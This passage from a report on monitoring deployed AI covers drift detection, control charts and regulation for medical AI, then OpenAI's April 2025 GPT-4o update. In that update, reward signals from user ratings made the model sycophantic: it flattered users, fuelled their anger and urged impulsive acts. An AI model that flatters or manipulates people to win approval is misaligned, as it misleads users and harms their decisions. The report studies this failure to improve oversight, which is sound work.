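The same count is nearly useless for noticing missed cases. The device in the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and specificity, raises 116 alerts per 1,000 scans when prevalence is 2%. If its sensitivity falls to 80%, it raises 114. The monthly total varies by about 10 from chance alone, so nobody would notice a difference of two. A hospital would need almost 160,000 scans to detect the drop in sensitivity reliably from the number of alerts.

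*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) shows output monitoring in practice, using two commercial chest X-ray products at two UK hospital trusts. The research team, which included staff of the monitoring platform's maker, processed 898 stored X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other. For each finding, the platform tracked whether the AI reported it more or less often than expected for patients of that age and sex. At the first trust, it signalled a change for four findings, including more reports of a mass in the middle of the chest.

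These four signals may be due to chance. Luis and colleagues set each chart to have a 5% chance of a false alarm, and used one chart for increases and another for decreases in each finding. A product that reports 20 findings would need 40 charts, and about two would give false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that they did not correct for this. They also had no confirmed diagnoses to check the signals against.

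The platform also monitored inputs, and flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays as unusual. Most of the flagged images had a visible problem, such as a badly positioned patient. But the method set its threshold a little above the 90th percentile, so it would flag just under a tenth of the images in almost any collection. The number of flags therefore doesn't show whether image quality had changed.

Monitoring can also track what people do with the AI's results. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the AI's findings in ten sessions over three months. At the first trust, agreement with the AI showed no trend. At the second, the statistical model's estimate of agreement rose from about 70% at the start to about 83% by the tenth session. This rise could be automation bias, or the readers could have learned that the AI was usually right. Reference labels would help to distinguish the two, because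 a reader with automation bias also accepts more of the AI's wrong answers.

### How many confirmed cases a test needs

Only confirmed diagnoses can show directly that a device misses more disease than before. The number required follows from a standard formula. Let p₀ be the sensitivity the device should have and p₁ the lower value the hospital wants to detect:

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

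The factor 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, in a one-sided test that looks only for a fall. The factor 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects a real fall of this size four times in five. For a fall from 90% to 80%:

n = [(1.645 × 0.30 + 0.842 × 0.40) / 0.10]² ≈ 69

All 69 must be people who have the disease. If 2% of scans show it, the hospital has to label about 3,450 scans to find them (69 / 0.02). At three minutes a scan, this would take a radiologist more than 170 hours. An equally large fall in specificity would take only about 70 labelled scans to detect, because nearly every scan is from a patient without the disease. Hospitals can therefore measure an increase in false alarms with far fewer labelled scans than they need to measure an increase in missed cases.

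Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, takes far more data: about 250 cases, or more than 12,500 scans. The formula assumes that the 90% is known exactly. If the hospital has to estimate it from an earlier sample, detecting even a fall to 80% takes about 157 cases in each period. Partly for this reason, the European Society of Radiology recommendations by Cuocolo and colleagues would require makers to state baseline accuracy with its uncertainty, for example as a 95% confidence interval.

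Checking subgroups separately takes many more scans. For five equally large age groups, the hospital needs 69 cases in each, or 17,250 scans in total if the disease is equally common in all of them. Running five tests also raises the chance of at least one false alarm to 23%. Bringing that chance back to about 5% requires a stricter limit for each test, which increases the number needed to about 107 cases per group and almost 27,000 scans in total. A group that makes up only 5% of patients is even harder to monitor. The hospital would have to collect 69,000 scans to find 69 cases in that group, although it would need to label only the 3,450 scans from that group.

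A hospital can reduce the number of scans it has to label by choosing more from patients who are likely to have the disease. Suppose it uses doctors' referral notes to select a tenth of the scans, and these contain 80% of the cases. The prevalence among them is 16%, so about 430 labelled scans, an eighth of the original number, yield 69 cases.

The drawback is that the sample now measures sensitivity only for patients whose doctors already suspected the disease. Suppose doctors did not suspect it in a fifth of the patients who have it, and the device's sensitivity for that group falls from 90% to 40% while staying at 90% for the rest. Overall sensitivity drops to 80%, the fall the test was meant to detect, but the sample shows no change. Labelling another 430 scans from the remaining patients would produce only about two cases, too few to estimate sensitivity for the unsuspected group. Heavy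 sampling of likely cases therefore works best for detecting changes that affect all patients, such as a new scanner, and worst for detecting failures in patients whose disease only the device could have caught.

### Control charts

The calculation above gives one result at the end of a fixed period, whereas a control chart is updated continually and raises an alarm when the results move further from normal than chance would explain. Manufacturers developed these charts a century ago to check the quality of their products. Hospitals already use them to monitor care, and Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) argue in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that hospitals should also apply them to AI.

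The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running score. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, give the formula for surgical complications, and the same formula works for cases that a device misses. With θ₀ for the acceptable miss rate and θ₁ for the rate that should trigger an alarm, the score starts at zero and changes with each confirmed case:

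Xᵢ = max(0, Xᵢ₋₁ + Wᵢ)

Wᵢ = ln(θ₁ / θ₀) if the device missed the case

Wᵢ = ln((1 − θ₁) / (1 − θ₀)) if the device detected it

For a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, θ₀ is 10% and θ₁ is 20%. A miss then adds 0.69 to the score and a detected case subtracts 0.12. Multiplying these by 8.5 and rounding gives 6 points for a miss and −1 for a detection. At the acceptable rate, ten cases contain one miss on average, so the score tends to fall by 3 points and stays near zero. At the higher rate, they contain two on average, and the score tends to climb by 4.

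The score cannot drop below zero, so a long run of good results cannot offset a later decline and hide it. According to Cordier and colleagues, this can happen with simpler charts that only add up the difference between observed and expected events.

The hospital sets the score at which the alarm sounds. A low limit gives early warnings and many false alarms. The table shows the average number of confirmed cases before an alarm, calculated for the rounded scores and a chart that starts at zero:

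| Alarm limit | Cases before a false alarm, if sensitivity stays at 90% | Cases before a correct alarm, if sensitivity falls to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 18 points | 184 | 32 |
| 24 points | 429 | 46 |
| 30 points | 923 | 61 |

Raising the limit from 18 to 30 makes false alarms five times rarer but only doubles the delay. For a hospital that takes 1,000 scans a month, with 20 confirmed cases among them, a limit of 18 means a false alarm about every nine months and a delay of about seven weeks. A limit of 30 means a false alarm about every four years and a delay of three months. The right choice depends on how much harm a missed case does and how much work an alarm causes. These figures assume that the hospital learns the correct diagnosis for every scan. If it labels only half of them, the time between false alarms and the delay both double.

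The chart can also trigger an alarm because the cases have become harder, for example when a hospital begins to see smaller tumours. A risk-adjusted CUSUM accounts for this by using an estimated probability of a miss for each patient, so that a miss in a difficult case adds fewer points. The accuracy of the adjustment depends on the model that estimates these probabilities.

A hospital can also chart the wrong measure. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. The model was trained on data from 2016 and 2017, with an AUC of 0.860. Over the following six years, its average AUC was slightly higher, at 0.875, but the average error in the predicted number of beds per day rose from almost zero to 7.4. A hospital that charted only the AUC would have missed this loss of calibration.

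### When the truth arrives late or not at all

Some outcomes take so long to appear that even a sensitive chart would raise an alarm too late. Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring an earlier outcome as a substitute. If a model predicts 30-day survival, the hospital can check how well it predicts five-day survival. The substitute doesn't have to meet the standard drug trials require, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation. The substitute will miss a change that affects only deaths after day five, so the hospital should still check the 30-day results when they arrive.

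Hospital records can also miss outcomes that occur elsewhere. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes how Vanderbilt University Medical Center monitors a model that predicts readmission. The center's records may omit patients who were readmitted to other hospitals. If a competitor opened nearby and the share of readmissions that went elsewhere rose from 10% to 30%, the recorded number would fall by more than a fifth. The model would then appear to overestimate the risk even though the patients had not changed.

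Even a carefully labelled sample can become misleading if the hospital never updates it. Kore and colleagues give the example of a hospital that checks a fixed sample of 90 men and 10 women every month, because that was once its mix of patients. If the device is wrong about 8% of the men and 20% of the women, the sample shows an error rate of about 9%. If women later make up 90% of the patients, the true rate rises to about 19%, but the sample still shows 9%. A simple input check doesn't measure errors, but it can detect the change in patients so that the hospital knows to update its sample.

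Computer-generated labels make large samples practical, but their accuracy can also drift. If radiologists start to phrase their reports differently, a program that extracts diagnoses from the reports may make new mistakes, which could hide a change in the device's performance or be mistaken for one. A hospital can guard against this by having a clinician check some of the labels each month.

Someone also has to keep the data. In the study by Luis and colleagues, the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second trust's data too late, so they could analyse inputs and outputs at only one of the two trusts. The EU's AI Act requires hospitals to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, according to Cuocolo and colleagues. Six months would have been enough for this study, but not for checking the AI's output against a cancer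 found two years after the scan. Cuocolo and colleagues also recommend that departments collect the data through a semi-automated system with dedicated staff. Relying on individual doctors to volunteer cases would have the same weaknesses as adverse event reports.

### When a correct prediction prevents the event

This section has so far assumed that the device's output does not change the correct answer. This is reasonable for a tool that detects a haemorrhage, since treating the patient does not remove the blood from the scan. The assumption is wrong for a tool that predicts an event doctors can still prevent.

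Feng and colleagues use the example of a system that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. It raises an alert, staff give fluids or drugs, and half an hour later the patient's blood pressure is normal. The record for that patient cannot show whether the alert was wrong or the treatment worked.

The effect on the statistics can be large. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would have the event if nobody intervened. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, and staff treat everyone it flags:

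| | No treatment | Treatment prevents half of events | Treatment prevents 90% of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events among the 200 flagged patients | 80 | 40 | 8 |
| Events among the 800 other patients | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 29% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 4% |

The model is the same in every column. With the best treatment, it helps prevent 72 events but appears almost useless. A CUSUM chart of missed cases would set off an alarm soon after the hospital began using the model, and an investigator who didn't know about the treatment might mistake its effect for drift.

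Retraining the model on recent records, the natural response to a fall in performance, would make matters worse in this case. In the last column, 4% of the flagged patients had an event, compared with 2.5% of the others. A new model trained on these records would learn that patients like the flagged ones are at little risk. If staff trusted it, they would stop treating those patients, and most of the 72 events would return.

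Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated such effects in 2023 with records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US health systems. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), they examined three situations:

- **A hospital retrains a model it already uses.** A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.
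- **A hospital builds a second model after using a first.** A model that predicted death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if a model for kidney injury had already been in use.
- **A hospital uses both models at once.** Each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

In the second situation, a model that helps doctors prevent kidney injury also prevents some deaths, because kidney injury can be fatal. The records of the patients who were saved then show the warning signs of death followed by survival. The team that builds the second model may not know that the first one influenced its data. In the third situation, doctors who act on one model's prediction change the patient's condition, which makes the other model's prediction outdated.

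The ranges are wide, and the losses in a real hospital would depend on how well the treatment works and how often doctors act on the predictions, with no losses if they ignore the model. In the simulation, no updating method preserved performance in every case (HealthDay, 2023), so Vaid and colleagues recommend that developers simulate their updating strategy at each hospital before using it.

Retraining is much safer when nobody can act to prevent the predicted outcome. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated five years of predictions about which children would be admitted. Without retraining, the model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its bed-prediction error roughly quadrupled. With weekly retraining, the AUC was still 0.838 in 2024 and the error had shrunk. Preparing a bed does not stop a child from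 needing it, so new records still accurately reflect which children are likely to be admitted.

### Measuring a model that doctors act on

The first remedy is to record what happened after each prediction, including whether anyone saw the alert, what treatment they gave and when. Vaid and colleagues urge hospitals to track every patient whose care a prediction has influenced. Without such a record, analysts cannot tell which outcomes the model altered. The record is hard to produce because a doctor may give fluids in response to the alert, the patient's appearance or both.

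Excluding the treated patients from the analysis does not solve the problem either. Doctors usually treat the flagged patients who look most ill, so those who remain are healthier than the typical flagged patient, and the model still appears to raise too many false alarms.

Causal adjustment tries to correct for this by giving some patients more weight. Suppose staff treated 80 of 100 flagged patients with similar records. Each of the 20 untreated patients then counts five times, once for themselves and once for each of four treated patients. If 8 of the 20 had the event, the analyst estimates that 40 of the 100 would have had it without treatment.

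This method works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the patient's risk. If the staff left 20 patients untreated because they looked well, but did not record this, perhaps only 2 of them would have the event. The estimate would then be 10 in 100, far below the true risk. The method also fails for any type of patient whom doctors always treat, because there are no untreated patients of that type to count more heavily. Feng and colleagues add that continuous monitoring makes the assumptions harder to defend, because they must hold at every point in time.

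Statistically, the best solution is to withhold the alerts from randomly selected patients. The model still scores these patients, but nobody sees the scores, so the outcomes show how well it predicts events under ordinary care. These patients could also provide retraining data unaffected by the alerts.

Withholding alerts to measure sensitivity is ethically difficult because it can harm patients. In the example above, the model has a sensitivity of 80%, and detecting a fall to 70% would take about 109 events. If 10% of patients have events, the hospital would have to withhold alerts on about 1,090 patients. If the model's sensitivity were still 80%, it would have flagged 87 of the 109 who had an event. If treatment prevents half of such events and nobody would have treated these patients without an alert, the measurement would harm about 44 people.

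Randomly withholding alerts is hard to justify once a hospital has good evidence that they help. It is much easier to justify when nobody knows whether they help, as with many of these products, because withholding them may harm nobody and the comparison would show whether patients benefit. Feng and colleagues note that hospitals' quality improvement work normally permits only minor departures from standard care. A hospital might randomly withhold alerts only for patients just above the alert threshold, who have the least to lose, but it would then not learn whether alerts help the patients with the highest scores.

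Hiding alerts from a random group of patients also has practical problems. A nurse who has worked with the alerts for a year may recognize the same pattern in a patient whose alert is hidden, so the model would still have some influence on the comparison group. A randomized trial can also outlast the version of the model it tests, as *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* warns. If the hospital kept a small random group permanently, it would not have to start again with each version, but some patients would then always go without the alerts.

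## Acting on a problem: updates, withdrawal and who is responsible

A hospital or maker that has confirmed a fault has six main options: warn users, change the alarm threshold, recalibrate the model, retrain it, return to an earlier version, or switch it off. The right choice depends on what caused the fault and how much harm the fault does before it is fixed. Some options are open only to the maker, and some need the FDA's permission.

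### Choosing a response

A warning is the quickest response, and it leaves the device in use. It works well when users can recognize the situations where the device fails. Surgeons could follow the instruction not to use a certain curette with TruDi because they could see which instrument they were holding. A warning that a device now misses 20% of haemorrhages instead of 10% is much less useful, because the radiologist still doesn't know which scans to distrust.

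Changing the threshold suits a model that still ranks patients well but flags too many or too few of them, as Mia did in Grampian. It always trades false alarms against missed cases. Setting separate thresholds for older and upgraded machines, as Mia's maker did, also means that staff could use the wrong one. If they kept the old, lower threshold after an upgrade, Mia would recall too many women, and somebody would soon notice. If they applied the higher threshold to a machine that had not been upgraded, Mia would miss more cancers, perhaps for years before anyone found out.

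Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks without changing how patients are ranked. It needs less data than retraining and can fully correct a pure change in prevalence, but it can do harm if the model has become inaccurate for only some patients. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for two equally large groups, and the true risk is still 10% in one but has risen to 30% in the other. The average true risk is now 20%, so an analyst who looks only at the average will double every prediction. The model then overestimates the risk in the first group and still underestimates it in the second. If the hospital sends alerts at a predicted risk of 15%, it also goes from flagging nobody in these groups to flagging everyone.

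Only retraining lets the model learn a new relation between inputs and outcome. It is also the riskiest change, because it can alter any of the model's outputs. As earlier examples showed, a retrained model can perform worse in a subgroup, or wrongly learn that patients were never in danger when staff had saved them by acting on its alerts. If the fault is in the data, an engineer should fix that first, which may make retraining unnecessary.

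Returning to an earlier version, the natural response to a bad update, brings back any other faults the update fixed, such as security holes. The old version may also no longer suit the hospital's equipment. If the harmful update was to a scanner rather than the AI, the hospital may be unable to reverse it.

Switching the device off immediately stops both its errors and its correct alerts. The University of Michigan could pause its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because its clinicians were still looking for sepsis themselves. A device that has replaced somebody's work is harder to switch off. A hospital whose AI reports 4,000 chest X-rays as normal would suddenly need radiologists to read them if it switched the AI off, so it should decide who would do this before it starts using the AI.

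### Who may make the change

| Response | Who can usually do it | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users | Maker or hospital | Whether staff received the warning and changed what they do |
| Change the threshold | Maker, or the hospital if the setting is adjustable | Missed cases and false alarms, in cases not used to choose the threshold |
| Recalibrate | Maker | Calibration in each subgroup, and the number of alerts |
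| Retrain | Maker | Everything, including old cases that the previous version got right |
| Return to an earlier version | Maker, or the hospital if the maker still supports that version | The old version on current data and equipment |
| Switch off | Maker or hospital | Whether the replacement routine finds the cases |

According to the FDA's guidance on change control, the maker of a device cleared through 510(k) needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in the intended use. The maker can make smaller changes immediately and document them in its quality system. Retraining may well require a submission, so a maker could know how to fix a fault and still have to wait months to release the correction.

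A hospital can stop using a device without asking anyone, but it can change the device's threshold only if the maker has made it adjustable. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that makers explain when hospitals may change the threshold, when each threshold is appropriate, and how users can see which one is active. A radiologist who works at two hospitals needs to know which threshold each one uses, because the same device can miss far more cases at one threshold than at another.

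Hospitals have more freedom with software that the FDA has not reviewed. For example, they can retrain version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on their own records, but they then have to do the testing that a device maker would normally do.

### Changes that the FDA authorizes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lists changes that the maker can foresee. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without waiting for review of a new submission. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. One early plan covered Caption Guidance, software that helps staff take usable ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorized the software through De Novo in February 2020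 and highlighted its plan in a 2021 policy document on AI software.

The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, reissued in August 2025. A plan has three parts. The right-hand column of the table shows what each part might contain for a hypothetical breast-screening AI that needs a new threshold whenever a mammography machine receives new software.

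| Part | Purpose | Possible content |
|---|---|---|
| Description of Modifications | Lists each planned change and the performance it must achieve | A new threshold for images from each new version of the machine's software |
| Modification Protocol | Sets out how the maker will develop, test and release the change, with pass marks fixed in advance | Choose the threshold on one set of screens and test it on another, from several sites. Release it only if it catches at least 85% of cancers |
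| Impact Assessment | Weighs the benefits and risks and explains how the tests control the risks | A higher threshold could miss cancers, and the 85% pass mark limits this |

A test on too few cancers cannot reliably show whether a new threshold meets the pass mark. If the maker tests the threshold on 35 cancers and it catches 32 (91%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%, so the true figure could easily be below the pass mark. If it catches 277 of 303, also 91%, the interval is 88% to 94%. The protocol should therefore state how many confirmed cases the maker must collect, but waiting for 303 cancers may leave the old threshold in place for a long time.

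The FDA treats it as a deviation if the maker does not or cannot follow the plan, for example because a retrained model fails its pass mark. Releasing the change anyway would generally make the device illegal to sell. However, the maker may choose not to use the plan, or file an ordinary submission instead. A plan helps only with changes that someone anticipated. Mia's maker could have planned for machine upgrades, but no maker of a sepsis model could have listed COVID-19 in advance.

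Congress also limited how far products can depart from what the FDA reviewed. A competitor that uses the device as its predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA authorized, without any changes later made under the plan. The modified version can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

The FDA recommends that the labeling tell users about the plan for changing the device, the changes made under it, the data behind those changes and the device's current performance. This would help auditors, who often can't find out what an update changed. But only about one in ten AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan.

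### What the FDA expects after sale

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers the whole life of an AI device. The agency advises makers to plan to monitor performance after sale and to watch for changes in the inputs and in how people use the device. The agency acknowledges that makers cannot fully control the settings in which their devices operate, and that testing before sale may not control every risk.

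The advice has limited force because the FDA generally does not require a maker to include a monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission, the route that nearly all authorized AI devices have taken. The main exception is for types of device, such as sepsis software, for which monitoring is already a special control. Makers that rely on monitoring to control a risk should also describe that monitoring in their submission.

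The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA listed finishing it among its top priorities for fiscal 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The final version will still consist of recommendations.

On 30 September 2025, the FDA also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The topics included data sources, monitoring tools and the events that should trigger a new assessment (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). The agency noted that makers evaluate many devices mainly on stored data or fixed benchmarks. These tests establish a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing conditions (Law, 2025, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety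 monitoring*).

### The 2026 paper on generative AI devices

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October. It concerns devices that can accept open-ended questions and give varying answers. The paper changes no policy, and the FDA leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what it discusses. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, describes three forms of monitoring that the agency is considering:

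- **Repeated benchmarking:** the maker repeats its tests on a schedule, and also after events such as a change to the underlying model.
- **Clinician review:** independent clinicians judge a sample of real inputs and outputs against criteria set in advance.
- **Monitoring for degradation:** the maker watches for changes in the patients, the data or the parts of the model, with predefined limits.

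Repeated benchmarking can reveal a change in the model, but it will miss a change in the patients if the test cases stay the same. Clinician review can reveal both, but it takes a lot of work. If 1% of a device's answers contain a serious error, clinicians would have to review about 800 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The FDA also asks whether AI "supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, and how to evaluate them.

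Many of these devices will depend on another company's model, which that company could change without the device maker doing anything. Covington reports that the FDA asks how device makers can detect such changes, for instance through contracts or technical controls. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes one technical control, a standard test that the device maker runs every night. The FDA is considering options for handling these changes that range from a note in the device maker's own records to authorization in advance, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

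The most contentious idea is that the FDA might accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more closely after sale. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions for makers, proposed this to the agency in 2024. It argues that a study before sale covers only one version of the device and one group of patients. Monitoring can catch failures nobody could have predicted, and the maker pays for it once the product is earning money.

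The argument is sound for new diseases and later updates, but many of the published failures were present from the first day. A maker could have found an unsuitable threshold or a misleading display without exposing any patients to it. As with clearances that expire, patients would use the device before the evidence was complete. The trade also depends on monitoring that few makers appear to plan for.

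In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) doubts that the FDA will act on the ideas in its paper. The agency has said before that data collected after sale could settle open questions about some higher-risk devices, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Lenz adds that the proposed controls after sale may require new legal powers. A month after publishing its paper, the FDA refused Harrison.ai's request to replace the review of some radiology software with monitoring. The refusal is consistent with the FDA's paper, which concerns how much evidence a review should require, because Harrison.ai wanted to skip the review altogether.

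### The FDA's capacity

More monitoring would also give the FDA more to read, and it has lost many of the people who could read it. In early 2025, its imaging and software unit lost AI scientists who had tried to "break" models and checked whether the models' performance deteriorated over time. Reuters reports that the Digital Health Center of Excellence, which makes policy on AI devices and led the work on the 2026 discussion paper, also lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. Two former employees said that the workload of some reviewers had nearly doubled.

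Andrew Nixon, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting AI experts. He did not say whether the remaining staff have enough time. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, has said that the agency cannot by itself oversee AI after it is sold, according to the Paragon Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025).

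### Makers' duties in Europe

European law is stricter about monitoring. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, every maker must run a monitoring system for each device, suited to its type and risk. The European Society of Radiology recommendations by Cuocolo and colleagues would add to these duties:

| Subject | Makers' duty under the Regulation | What the radiologists recommend |
|---|---|---|
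| Monitoring system | Collect and assess data on safety and performance throughout the device's life | Have the system ready on the day a hospital starts to use the device, and extend it with each new function |
| Clinical data | Keep collecting clinical evidence from real use | Let hospitals see the performance data, and request combined data from all users |
| Serious incidents | Report and investigate them | Hospitals should consider telling the referring doctor and the patient |
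| Other incidents | Look for trends and report them | Let users record problems where their colleagues can see them |

The duty to report trends is the most relevant to drift. American makers report individual events, but European makers must also look for patterns in incidents that were not serious. This could reveal a gradual rise in false alarms, but not a fall in sensitivity if nobody recognized the missed cases as incidents.

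The recommendations are not binding. Fourteen experts voted on 13 proposals, and 12 reached the required 75% agreement. The panel came from the society's own committees, which may explain why most of the recommendations place more responsibility on makers than on hospitals. Yet the EU's AI Act also gives hospitals duties, such as watching for unexpected outputs. Many radiologists are not ready for these duties. In a survey by the society, only 29% of respondents already using AI devices said they were familiar with the rules on devices and monitoring.

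### The gap between maker and hospital

A maker knows how it built the model and what each update changed, but it usually can't see a hospital's diagnoses or when the hospital upgraded its scanners. The hospital has that information but can't inspect the model. In Grampian, the researchers could connect the jump in recalls to the scanner upgrades because they had local records, and sharing the data let the maker set new thresholds. Few hospitals have a research team that works with the maker like this.

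Many hospitals do some testing of their own. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analyses a 2023 survey in which 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% said they had checked accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins or in a larger health system were more likely to test. These figures are self-reported, and a single check before launch would not reveal a later decline in performance. Solaiman (2025) writes in *From Bench to Bedside* that most hospitals have no committee to assess AI.

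*Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* (Bennett, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes growing calls for every site to test a model before using it and to repeat the tests afterwards. Even with enough staff, a small hospital would struggle to do this because it sees too few cases. If it did 150 relevant scans a month and 2% showed the disease, it would need almost two years to collect the 69 confirmed cases required to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%.

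Ten such hospitals could collect 69 cases in less than three months by pooling their data. The common monitoring standards that the radiology society has called for would make this easier, and the maker is well placed to organize the pooling because it deals with all the hospitals. But pooled results can hide a failure at one site. If sensitivity falls to 50% at one of the ten hospitals and stays at 90% at the others, the combined figure is still 86%.

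Each hospital therefore also needs a simple check of its own, which can detect a fall that large with few cases. For example, it could investigate whenever the device misses at least three of eight confirmed cases. The device would miss that many 4% of the time if sensitivity were still 90%, but 86% of the time if it were 50%. The small hospital would have eight confirmed cases in less than three months.

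## How general AI systems change after release and who watches them

A locked medical device runs the same model until its maker issues a new version, so if a hospital's results change in the meantime, something other than the model has changed. Users of a chatbot or coding agent cannot assume this, because the provider runs the system on its own computers and can change it for every user at once, sometimes several times a month and without an announcement.

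| What changes | Example | How a user might learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, under the same name | Release notes, if the provider writes them |
| The system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider adds to each conversation | Anthropic told its coding agent to keep answers short | Usually only from the answers |
| Default settings | Anthropic reduced how long its coding agent reasons before answering | A notice in the product |
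| Serving, meaning the hardware and software that run the model | Anthropic's system sent requests to the wrong servers | Only from the answers |
| Tools and memory | A coding agent lost its record of why it had made earlier choices | Only from the agent's behaviour |
| Use | People began to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice | Hardly at all, since the change shows only across many users |

Only the last row describes drift in the sense used for medical devices. A provider's change that does harm is an update failure. Memory is a mixed case because it adds material from past conversations to the model's input, so the same model can answer the same question differently.

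A version number gives limited protection. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) reports that Anthropic has said it does not change a released model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, without changing the version number. But the weights are only one of the parts in the table that can change. Users also have trouble noticing a change because the systems normally give varying answers to the same question (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*), so one bad answer may be due to chance.

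### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also saw memory worsen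 the problem in some cases, though it had no evidence that it does so broadly.

OpenAI had tested the update in four main ways:

| Test before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on stored test sets | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
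| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users who received the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testing | Long hands-on conversations with the model | Some testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off" |

None of these tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh their unease against the good results from the evaluations and the A/B test, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

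The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so a more sycophantic model can get better ratings. OpenAI had also just trained the model on users' ratings, and the A/B test partly relied on the same kind of rating. The test was therefore partly measuring whether training had improved those ratings, without showing whether that was a good aim. Epic's early results for its sepsis model had a similar weakness, because the company had defined sepsis partly by what doctors did once they suspected it.

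After the release, OpenAI spent two days monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, though OpenAI does not say which signal was decisive. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A medical device maker could rarely act so fast. OpenAI could because it controlled the model centrally, but that control had also allowed it to put the faulty version in front of every user within two days.

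A test for sycophancy before release would probably have caught the fault, since OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged such behaviour. Drift in how people used ChatGPT may have made the consequences worse, because flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop a treatment than to someone polishing a cover letter. OpenAI writes that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

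OpenAI did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the effects to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates, test for sycophancy, and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B test results are good.

### Three faults in serving Claude

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) blames three faults in the systems that run the models:

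| Fault | Period | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August to early September | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers |
| A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code |
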